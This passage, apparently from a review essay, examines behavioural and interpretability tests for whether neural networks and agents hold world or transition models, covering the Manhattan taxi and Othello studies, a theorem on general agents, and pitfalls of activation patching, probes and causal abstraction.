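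Psychologists call this policy revaluation, since the agent has to change what it would do later to choose well now. It matters for states an agent considers and rejects, because the stored visits cover only the futures that the agent's current policy leads to. A rejected exit therefore gets a count of zero, whatever lies behind it.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version of these tests for people. Participants see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a reward. The experimenters then swap either the rewards or the third stimuli, and show participants only the last two stimuli of each sequence. Finally, participants choose between the two starting stimuli, which they haven't seen since the change.

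According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Ida Momennejad and colleagues found in 2017 that people have difficulty when transitions change or when a change calls for a new policy. A successor representation would produce this pattern, which Momennejad and colleagues called a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

A transition model that learns slowly could also produce part of it. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates an agent that corrects its reward estimates by 90 per cent of the error at each observation but its transition estimates by only 30 per cent. In the maze above, one look at g1's new reward would bring this agent's estimate from 10 down to 1, and it would go right. But after one look at each swapped passage, it would still believe with probability 0.7 that a leads to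 g1. It would value turning left at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 and turning right at 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5, so it would still go left. After a second look at each passage, the values would be 7.45 and 7.55, and it would go right. An experimenter should therefore check that the agent chooses correctly at the place where the change occurred before drawing conclusions from its choice at S.

An agent can also have a model but act from habit instead. Rats that have practised an action for a long time may keep doing it after the experimenter has made its reward worthless. Russek and colleagues review studies in which rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, still adjusted to the change in reward despite long practice. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum prevented rats from adjusting. A well-practised rat that fails the test may therefore have the knowledge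 it needs but not act on it, as Luo and colleagues found with language models in a grid.

An agent that passes a reward test doesn't rely on cached values alone, but it may still lack a transition model. Latent learning is a reward test, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models it without requiring the agent to predict one step at a time. Passing a transition or policy test is better evidence of a transition model, although an agent can also pass by replaying stored experiences between the discovery and the test to update its cached values.

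### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best-known detour tests on a neural network. The researchers trained networks of the kind used for language models to give directions in Manhattan. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. From the start, the destination and the directions so far, such as "east" or "north", each network had to predict the next direction. Some networks trained on shortest routes and others on random walks.

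The network trained on shortest routes produced the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time for pairs of places not in its training data. A linear probe recovered the current intersection from the network's activations in 91 per cent of cases, and the network's most probable next turn was almost always legal.

Vafa and colleagues show why making legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. In their version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, and play until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, ignoring the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of board states. Most pairs of boards allow the same next moves, so only a long sequence of moves can distinguish them.

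Vafa and colleagues therefore measured two other abilities that a network with an accurate map should have, which they call compression and distinction. In these tests, a network accepts a continuation of a route if it gives every turn in the continuation a probability above 1 per cent. Compression is the ability to accept the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Distinction is the ability to accept continuations after one route that it rejects after another route leading to a different state.

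The researchers also forced the networks off their routes. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Share of true distinctions found | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
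| Valid routes, detours at 1% of turns | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |

The training data for shortest routes averaged about 41 tokens per route. If the test routes were about as long, a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn would affect roughly a third of them. That is close to the share that failed, so a single detour was apparently often enough to make a route fail.

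This experiment tests the networks in states that didn't appear in training. It isn't a detour test in Tolman's sense, because no street closed and the networks didn't have to learn a new fact. Training data made up only of shortest routes contains few examples of how to continue after a wrong turn, while random walks contain many.

The same contrast appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games after forced moves, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. The editing experiments used the network trained on random games, so they provide little evidence about how an expert-trained network would perform outside its usual lines of play.

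Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the Manhattan networks' routes. They sampled routes between 6,400 pairs of places, then drew streets between the real intersections to fit those routes, using real streets wherever possible. Even for the network trained on random walks, the resulting map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Occasional mistakes don't explain this map, because adding random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors produced a map much closer to Manhattan.

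That network still handled most detours well, so an agent can behave robustly even when the map recovered from its choices is incoherent. The network may have learned which turns work in most places without a consistent record of where they lead.

These networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters and were trained only on directions, so their failures are poor evidence about much larger current models. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) applies the same benchmark to a network trained to predict several tokens ahead.

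### What a trained network assumes on a new task

How a network learns something new could also reveal a world model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a sequel to the taxi study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether trained networks rely on the state when learning an unfamiliar task.

For Othello, the researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1. They then fine-tuned a trained network, continuing its training on a small number of labelled games, and examined the labels it gave to other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. No single answer is correct for boards the network hasn't seen labelled. But if the network bases its labels on the board, two games that reach the same board should get the same label every time, and games that reach different boards should often get different labels.

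On scales where 1 is perfect, the Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. After the same fine-tuning, a network that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello did not make the network more consistent about identical boards, and it made the network more likely to treat different boards as the same.

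The trained networks were more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned another type of network to draw the board, it often got discs wrong but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. It was originally trained to predict legal moves, which doesn't require every detail of the board.

This is compatible with the experiments in which editing an encoded disc changed Othello-GPT's predictions, because a network can use its encoded board for the task it was trained on and still not rely on the board when it learns a different task from a few examples. The distinction matters for planning because an agent given a new goal needs to apply what it knows about states to that goal. Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better scores were also better at learning new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had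 more discs.

They ran a similar test with planets. A network trained on simulated orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Its force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best described them in five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One depended on a single mass and ignored distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

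Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network's design caused the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. A linear probe on the trained network's tokens recovered coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. The network needs accurate distances to compute a force that depends on them.

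Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. With the last 100 positions as input, a network encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well. The network with the longer input made better predictions.

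Networks with quite different internal models can therefore predict future states accurately. A network that continues an ellipse can forecast the path of an undisturbed planet, but it would need to represent something like a force to predict the effect of a new push. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to do better in unfamiliar situations, but this is speculation. Their linear probes showed that a network can encode the force. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so they didn't show that it would apply the force to a new task.

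Fine-tuning also changes the weights of the network being tested. The subtitle of *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics", suggests that this may damage the knowledge the test is supposed to reveal. If so, a poor score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the knowledge was missing beforehand.

### A theorem about capable agents

The taxi networks' routes yielded an inaccurate map. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that the map will be accurate if the agent is capable enough.

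They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. The agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or choices between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps.

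The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's internal design or training. They prove that its policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

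If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.8 is at most √(0.32 / 50) = 0.08. If the agent does as well on goals of up to 401 steps, the limit falls to 0.04. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode an accurate model if its goals are long enough. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, however, the limit at 101 steps is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned anything about rare events.

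The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of the delivery robot's pushes and then swings shut. The researcher gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- turn left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- turn right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot's first turn shows which outcome it is pursuing. An ideal robot turns right when k is 6, because the chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent, and left when k is 7, because the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent. The researcher takes the value of k at which the robot switches, subtracts a half and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of 6.5 / 10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The researcher needs only the robot's first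 turn for each k, so the robot doesn't have to push the door.

This method requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is perfect at reaching immediate goals but has no competence beyond them, its choices reveal nothing definite about the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target on the next step, not how likely that action is to succeed. If every action had the same effect, for instance, any choice would be perfect, whatever the probabilities were.

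The result is more informative than the "good regulator theorem" of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must model it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem establishes only that a good controller follows a deterministic policy, which could be to take the same action in every state. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that agents less general than those in Richens and colleagues' theorem also encode enough information to recover a model.

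Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals built from 50 repetitions, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the method can work even when the theorem's assumption of competence is violated.

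Longer goals hardly helped with the least experienced agents, whose error never fell below 0.155. This is probably because those agents had inaccurate models, and longer goals can't recover knowledge an agent doesn't have. The researchers had built the agents to learn a transition model and plan with it, so the experiment confirms that the method can recover a model from an agent known to use one. It didn't test a model-free agent, for which the result would be more surprising.

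### Why a recovered model may go unused

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show whether an agent plans with the model its policy encodes, since the policy could be a collection of reflexes. Suppose an engineer makes a table of a planning robot's first move for every situation and every goal up to some length, then builds a second robot that only looks up its moves in the table.

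Both robots make the same choices, so the researcher gets 0.65 for both from the questions about the stiff door, even though no part of the second robot predicts whether the door will open.

The method can also miss a model that an agent uses. If an agent predicts well but makes mistakes when searching through its predictions, its choices may be too poor to reveal the model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might find the model in such a case.

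Changing the environment can distinguish the two robots, although the theorem doesn't cover this because it assumes fixed transition probabilities. Suppose someone oils the door, and each robot discovers this while next to it. The planner can update one number and then choose new routes from anywhere in the building. If the other robot's table lists only places and goals, that robot will behave as before. If the table also lists what the robot has observed, and the engineer included cases in which the door had changed, that robot will pass the test too.

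Such a table soon becomes impractical, because 30 doors that may each be stiff or oiled have 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) combinations, and the table needs entries for each one. A planner needs only 30 numbers and a way to calculate with them. If a robot were tested on a random sample of these combinations and chose well on its first attempt at each, it would almost certainly not be relying on such a table. Its choices still wouldn't show whether it predicted each door's state when it reached the junction or had worked out its new routes before it got there.

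## Where these tests fail for neural networks

To find out which of these the robot did, a researcher would have to look inside it with probes and interventions, which can also give misleading results. An agent may pass a test for planning without using a model to plan (a false positive), or fail the test even though it does plan with a model (a false negative). Some networks also lack the separate parts named in the philosophical criteria, so it is unclear what would count as passing for them.

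### Edits that work through a dormant pathway

If a researcher edits the robot's "crate" signal and the robot turns right, it is natural to conclude that the robot normally uses that signal. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this conclusion can be wrong. They examine activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. If h is the set of activations in the present run, h′ is the set in the other run and v is a direction of length 1, then patching along v gives

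h_patched = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The patch replaces only how far the activations extend along v.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units whose output always equals its input x:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The third hidden unit, h₃, carries the input to the output. The first, h₁, also holds a copy of the input but does not affect the output. The second, h₂, can affect the output but is 0 on every ordinary input. Suppose x is 1, and the researcher patches from a run in which x was 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction midway between h₁ and h₂ also changes the output to 5. The patch spreads the difference in h₁ between the two runs over both units, adding 2 to each. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This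 patch works through h₂, a pathway the network does not use on ordinary inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sentences such as "Mary and John went out. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research found that certain attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that a nearby feed-forward layer contributes almost nothing. Makelov's team searched that layer for a direction that would make the model favour the wrong name. Patching along the best direction removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds. Patching the whole layer should have done at least as much, but it slightly strengthened the preference.

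They suggest a check. The hidden part of this layer has 3,072 numbers and its output has 768, so the output weights ignore at least three quarters of the possible directions. One can split v into a part that those weights ignore and a part that they read, then patch along the second part alone. In the feed-forward layer, this reduced the effect from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent. In the model's main pathway, where they expected a real signal, a similar check reduced the effect only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent. (Above 100 per cent, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

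Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, they split the direction of h₃ in the same way and patched along the part that the output weights read. The output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ failed the check even though it carries the signal. However, they did not rescale that part to length 1, as the patching formula requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because the last weights of a network with a single output can read only one direction. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the check works.

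Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the language-model results. The patch in the feed-forward layer made the model give the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also point out that a preference can lose half its strength without any change in behaviour, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a signal, so three patches of this strength could change the output even if one can't. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that this fitting may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer.

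Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", since a dormant pathway is a real fact about a network. That is true, but the pathway only shows what someone could make the robot do by editing the network. To claim that the robot plans, a researcher needs evidence of what it does when nobody edits it.

### How often edits succeed for the wrong reason

Dormant pathways are a danger because interventions often create activations that no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's ordinary activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common intervention methods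 produce activations outside the ordinary set.

Grant and colleagues consider an edited activation's departure from ordinary ones harmless if it lies in directions that the rest of the network ignores, and harmful if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in situations the researcher didn't test. The harm also depends on the claim being tested, because an edit that is harmless to a claim about a whole layer can still mislead researchers about the steps inside it. They propose adding a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to ordinary ones. In one experiment on a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty did this without making the interventions less accurate. They describe it as a first step, since it reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones.

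Researchers usually can't tell which successful edits worked for the wrong reason, because they don't know the true mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The planted units are inactive on every test prompt and activate only when an intervention pushes the network outside its usual range. If a successful edit stops working when the researchers switch these units off, it worked through the wrong mechanism.

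They first tested whether the misleading edits, which depended on planted pathways, were the furthest from ordinary activations. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying these edits in every model. The misleading edits tended to look closer to ordinary activations than the others did, so researchers can't rely on these measures to find them.

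Their own test looks at what happens later in the network. For each later neuron, they record the range of activity in ordinary runs that give the same answer. They then repeat the edited run, hold every neuron within its range, and calculate

score = (preference before − preference after) / typical ordinary preference,

setting negative scores to zero. If an edit produces a preference of 4 for "she", holding the neurons within range leaves 1, and a typical preference is 3, then the score is 1. A high score means that the decision depended on unusual activity.

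A detector can be rated by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than another success, where 0.5 is guessing. This test reached 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their ranges, partly because the test is designed to suppress such activity. When the pathway kept every neuron within its range and only the combination of activity was unusual, the rating fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. An improved version recovered much of the loss in some cases but not in others, and Liu and Chen call the problem open.

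How the researcher chooses the edit also matters. When Liu and Chen trained an edit to change the model's answer while easily detected pathways were present, between 81 and 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. Training that rewards only the right output does not favour the right mechanism. On GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity later in the network cut the share to under 5 per cent.

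In models without planted pathways, the test found almost no wrong-mechanism successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models (at most 0.8 per cent). When the researchers barred the optimiser from the directions that carry the signal in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of its successes on a grammar task depended on unusual activity. Since the test misses some pathways, the low figures don't prove that the other edits worked as they seemed to.

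The same problem could affect the Sokoban interventions, which used directions that probes had learned for decoding plans. Those directions are probably less exposed to it because nobody had optimised them to change the player's moves, but running the same kind of check on them would be better evidence than this argument.

### Mappings flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Some researchers use causal abstraction to test a whole hypothesis about a network's computation at once. They write down a simpler algorithm, such as "predict whether the right-hand corridor is blocked, then turn away from it", and look for a mapping between its variables and the network's activations. If changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching activations, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm. Interchange accuracy is the share of these changes that have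 matching effects.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between them is unrestricted. Roughly, the assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every output is reachable from some activation. A powerful enough mapping can then recover the input from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and output new activations that make the network produce the required output. A researcher could therefore "find" crate prediction in the dim-light robot because the mapping would do the predicting.

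Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, reaching 100 per cent interchange accuracy on the task with the two names using untrained language models with random weights. Restricting the mapping to linear functions prevents the trivial match, but there is growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear mapping would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be.

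Li and colleagues limit the problem by fixing a class of simple functions in advance, but that doesn't show that the network's later layers extract information in the same simple way. Comparison with a random network also helps, and the nonlinear Othello probes passed that test easily. Sutter and colleagues found that a model needs a less complex mapping for a perfect match as training progresses, so the complexity required may be more informative than whether a match exists.

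An algorithm that matches a network well may not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that many algorithms can fit the same network. One might predict states while another looks up situations in a table. To choose between them, a researcher needs a case where they give different results, such as a corridor that isn't in the table.

### Replay that looks like prediction

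An agent can also pass a behavioural test by replaying old experiences. Suppose the experimenter swaps the last passages in the maze from the previous section, so that b now leads to the larger reward at g1. An agent with cached values visits a and b and learns that a is now worth 5 and b is worth 10.

Suppose the agent replays two stored memories before it returns to S. In one, it turned left at S and arrived at a, so it lowers the value of left from 10 to 5. In the other, it turned right and arrived at b, so it raises the value of right from 5 to 10. Back at S, it goes right on the first attempt, as an agent with a transition model would. Yet each memory recorded a single step the agent had actually taken, and the agent never represented the route from S through b to g1.

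This replay counts as planning under van Hasselt and colleagues' broad definition, but not under the narrower one, because the agent at S only chooses the larger of two stored numbers. A researcher can separate replay from planning at S in an artificial agent by disabling replay between the discovery and the test. If the agent still goes right, it must have combined the facts in some other way.

Rollouts without input have a similar weakness. When its camera input is cut off, a recurrent network might replay a run from training. If the test uses the same corridor and the same actions, the replay will match the true states perfectly. The experimenter therefore has to test for a prediction that no training run contains. Suppose the robot has driven only in corridors with a wall at 3.5 metres, and just before the cut-off it sees one at 2.5 metres. After two forward commands from 2.0 metres,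 a replay would put the robot at 3.5 metres, while a prediction that accounts for the new wall would put it at 2.5.

The new wall rules out playback of the whole run, but not recall of smaller pieces. The robot may remember what happened when it drove into a wall from half a metre away and apply that memory here. At some point, recombining remembered pieces to fit the present state becomes hard to distinguish from having a transition model.

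### Components that compensate for damage

Suppose the robot does use a prediction about the crate, and a researcher deletes that prediction to see what changes. The robot may still turn left because another part of the network takes over. Researchers call this self-repair, and it makes the test underestimate the effect of what was deleted. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others (2023), who removed components from language models and found that later, normally inactive components became active.

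For example, one component might add 3 to the robot's preference for turning left. A second, backup component adds nothing while the first works, but adds 2.8 when it stops. Deleting the first component therefore lowers the preference by only 0.2, so a researcher may conclude that the robot hardly uses it.

One remedy is to hold the backup at its ordinary value while deleting the first component, which makes the preference fall by the full 3. But in ordinary runs the backup never stays at that value when the first component is missing, so this creates the kind of unnatural state that leads to false positives. Another remedy is to replace the signal with a different plausible one, such as one that places the crate in the left-hand corridor, because a backup that responds to missing information may not respond when the information is wrong. Editing every place that holds the information at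 once can also work, as with Othello-GPT, where later layers partly restored the original board after an edit to a single layer.

Because of self-repair, a deletion that changes nothing is weaker evidence than a replacement that has the predicted effect. If deleting the crate's position doesn't change the robot's turn, the researcher doesn't yet know whether the robot doesn't use that signal or has another copy of it. This ambiguity doesn't arise when replacing the position changes the turn as predicted, because a backup hasn't hidden the effect.

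### Models in a form the probe can't read

A probe may fail because it is trained to detect the wrong description, as when researchers used linear probes to look for black and white discs in Othello-GPT instead of "mine" and "yours". A test may also cover too small a part of the network. A researcher who tested only single attention heads in GPT-2 would have concluded that it had no signal recording which name came first. Wu and colleagues tested each head separately in the layer where this signal emerges and got an interchange accuracy of 0 per cent every time. The two most important heads together reached less than 20 per cent, the layer's whole attention output about 48 per cent, and the main pathway just after it about 70 per cent.

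Baker and colleagues make a similar point about brain scans, where information may be present but too localised or too brief for the scanner to detect. Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, so a failure to find information there is harder to explain this way. But a plan could still be spread over several ticks of a recurrent network, and a probe of a single tick would then find only part of it, if anything.

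A more powerful probe is the obvious remedy, but it brings back the problem that Sutter and colleagues describe. A researcher can limit the risk by testing the probe on new examples and on a random network, then editing what it finds. If the edit has the predicted effect on several choices, the model probably isn't an artifact of the probe. If every probe fails, the information isn't available in the forms tested, but the network may still have a model.

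### When blank input breaks a working model

Cutting off observations is supposed to show whether a network can predict without them. But the network still needs some input, and researchers often supply a black image or a row of zeros. A network that hasn't learned to treat these inputs as missing observations will process them as real ones, so the delivery robot may respond to a black image as if the lights were out.

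In the earlier emulator example, two +1 commands took the robot's estimate from 2.0 metres to 4.0 with the sensor properly disconnected. If the experimenter instead sends readings of 0 and leaves the gain at 0.5, the robot first predicts 3.0 and corrects halfway toward zero, to 1.5. After the second command it predicts 2.5 and corrects to 1.25. The false readings caused all of the error, but the final estimate makes the transition model look useless.

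Experiments on animals have the same difficulty. Frogs will hunt cardboard shapes that move like worms, which suggests that they don't rely on the features the cardboard lacks. Baker and colleagues note that this inference fails if frogs use a different mechanism for unnatural objects than for real prey.

Training the agent with missing observations, as Freeman et al. and Wijmans et al. did, solves the problem for that agent. But the agent may develop a predictor because of this training, so its success doesn't show that the original agent had one. With an agent that trained normally, a researcher can feed the network's predicted observation back in as its next input, if it produces one. Otherwise, the researcher can try several substitutes, such as the last real image or an image of an empty corridor. Each gives the network some false information. For example, the last image implies that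 the robot hasn't moved.

Passing this test is therefore more informative than failing it. A network that correctly predicts the outcomes of several different action sequences with blank input has passed a hard test, but a network may fail either because it lacks a transition model or because it processes the blank input as an observation of darkness.

### When the same units hold the map and read it

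Gładziejewski describes the vehicle and the consumer as separate parts of a mechanism. One could remove either the car's groove or its steering wheel and leave the other intact.

A recurrent network may have no such division. The same units can hold the estimated position of the crate, compute the next estimate and help select the turn. In the Sokoban player, the channels that store a route also extend it and influence the next move. Baker and colleagues warn in general against assuming neat modules, since one group of neurons may serve many functions and one function may involve many groups. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that interchange accuracy rests on the related assumption that each variable of the algorithm has its own set of activations, which may not be true of real networks.

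One can sometimes separate the vehicle from its consumer by time. A unit's activation at one time step is the vehicle, and the computation that uses it at the next step is the consumer, even if the result ends up in the same unit. This fits Gładziejewski's view of function, on which a part is a consumer because of what it contributes to the larger mechanism, whatever its history. That view allows one part to make two contributions.

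Directions of activation can also separate roles that individual units mix. For example, the sum of two units' activations might encode the distance to the crate while their difference controls the turn. Changing the activations from 3 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the encoded distance from 4 to 6 but leaves the turning signal at 2, so a researcher can edit one without directly changing the other. However, dormant pathways arise specifically when researchers work with directions.

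Neither method works if every change to the encoded position also changes how the network uses positions. The researcher then can't tell whether the robot turned right because it now predicted a clear corridor or because the edit changed how it chooses. Gładziejewski's definition of weak decoupling has separate clauses for the vehicle and the consumer, but in such a network both clauses refer to the same thing.

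### A model in the weights and states in the activations

A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, while its activations change with each input. In the Sokoban player, the kernels are weights and the routes are activations. It is therefore unclear whether the weights or the activations are the vehicle that must be decouplable.

If the vehicle is the weights, decoupling is trivial, because no crate the robot meets after training affects them. The weights behind the dim-light habit are decoupled in the same way. If the vehicle is the activations, decoupling is harder to achieve, but the activations may represent only one predicted position at a time and contain no general rule about pushing.

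The most natural view is that a transition model consists of both weights and activations, just as Gładziejewski's miniature car needs both a working mechanism and a current position on the track. Researchers can then test each part differently. Changing the activations that encode a crate's position should change the predictions for that crate, while changing the weights that encode "a push moves it one square" should change the predictions for all crates. Long inputs complicate this division, because a language model that reads in its prompt that a certain door is stiff then holds information about how the door moves in its activations rather than its weights.

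Editing weights isn't a reliable way to find where a model is stored, either. A standard method for changing a fact in a language model replaces a layer's weights W with

W′ = W + abᵀ,

which adds the output a whenever the layer's input resembles the pattern b, in proportion to the resemblance. Earlier researchers had noticed that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They approximated these edits with changes to activations along a single direction, then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. On a scale where 1 means that the model is certain of the new answer, every score fell below 0.001. The weight edits had probably built a new pathway instead of altering a stored fact. Likewise, if someone changes a robot's weights and it starts to predict that crates slide two squares, this doesn't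 show that those weights held the original rule.

### When a connection counts as cut

It is hard to say when strong decoupling begins in a network with memory. Suppose the robot's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and its context holds the last 100 camera frames. The crate appears only in frame 40, and the robot reaches the junction at frame 90.

The crate has not affected the camera in the 50 frames since frame 40, but the network can still access frame 40 directly until it drops out of the context at frame 140. A recurrent network can't do this, because everything it retains from frame 40 has passed through its changing internal state. The two robots may behave identically, but only the recurrent one has had to carry the crate's position forward.

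One possible test is whether moving the crate now would change anything in either robot. It would not, so by this test both have lost contact with the crate. This agrees with counting only connections that exist at the moment of action, but it also makes strong decoupling very easy to achieve, because any network with a context window is then decoupled from everything it has observed but no longer observes.

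In a stricter test, a researcher could block the network's access to frame 40 after, for example, frame 60. If the robot still avoids the crate, later activations must carry the crate's position. Wijmans and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they erased the older part of a navigator's memory. If the robot fails, the result is again ambiguous, because the network may never have run with part of its context missing.

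The difference matters less for predicted states. An old image of the crate doesn't show where the crate would go if the robot pushed it, so a network that can consult frame 40 still needs a transition model to predict that. Questions about what actions would do therefore avoid much of the dispute over what counts as cut.

### Errors that only training could correct

Gładziejewski's fourth condition is that the mechanism can detect its own errors. During training, a program compares a world model's predictions with the actual observations and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. This is close to his predict-and-compare strategy. The comparison usually stops when training ends, so the robot may predict a crate, find an empty corridor, and make the same prediction the next day.

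The mechanism meets the error-detection condition, at least during training, if it includes the training program that compares predictions with feedback. That comparison was never part of the finished network. Gładziejewski says that error detection needs components inside the mechanism, such as a feedback channel and something that compares the feedback with the prediction. This favours counting only the finished network as the mechanism, in which case many trained networks would fail the condition.

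A network with fixed weights can still detect errors. During training, it can learn to react to surprises with its activations alone, as the blind navigators do when they remember collisions. For Gładziejewski, a reliable signal that changes what the mechanism does next is enough, and the network doesn't have to represent the fact that it was wrong.

To test for this, a researcher can let the robot predict a clear corridor, then show it a crate there and see whether it takes another route. The Sokoban player did something like this when new walls blocked its planned route. But a network could also respond to the new image directly, without comparing it with the prediction. To show that the network makes the comparison, the researcher would have to keep the new image fixed, change only the earlier prediction, and find that the internal error signal changes.

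### Measuring decoupling or giving up the categories

One response to these unclear cases is to treat decoupling as a matter of degree. Instead of asking whether a model works without its object, a researcher measures for how long it works and how far from familiar conditions. For a given level of unfamiliarity d and an acceptable error ε, the horizon is

H(d, ε) = the largest number of steps for which the average prediction error stays below ε.

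Suppose the robot's predictions stay within half a metre of the truth for 40 steps in corridors like those in training and for 12 steps in new ones. Repeating the last remembered position might stay that accurate for 2 steps in both, and replaying old runs might do so for 40 steps in familiar corridors and 2 in new ones. The 12 steps in new corridors are then the best evidence that the robot predicts. The researcher can also report separate horizons with and without access to old camera frames, and needn't decide which one measures true decoupling.

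This response fits the findings so far. MuZero's errors were larger over more steps and for actions it took more rarely, so any single cut-off between having a model and lacking one would be arbitrary. The response also fits Gładziejewski's own view that mechanisms count as representational because they are similar enough to typical cases such as maps, since similarity comes in degrees.

The test's main weakness is that the robot might predict 40 steps ahead and still choose its actions by habit. Unfamiliarity is also hard to measure, because two corridors may look different but require the same knowledge, or look alike but differ in the one way that matters. A researcher would also need to measure whether the robot uses its predictions, such as by testing how often changing a predicted outcome changes its choice.

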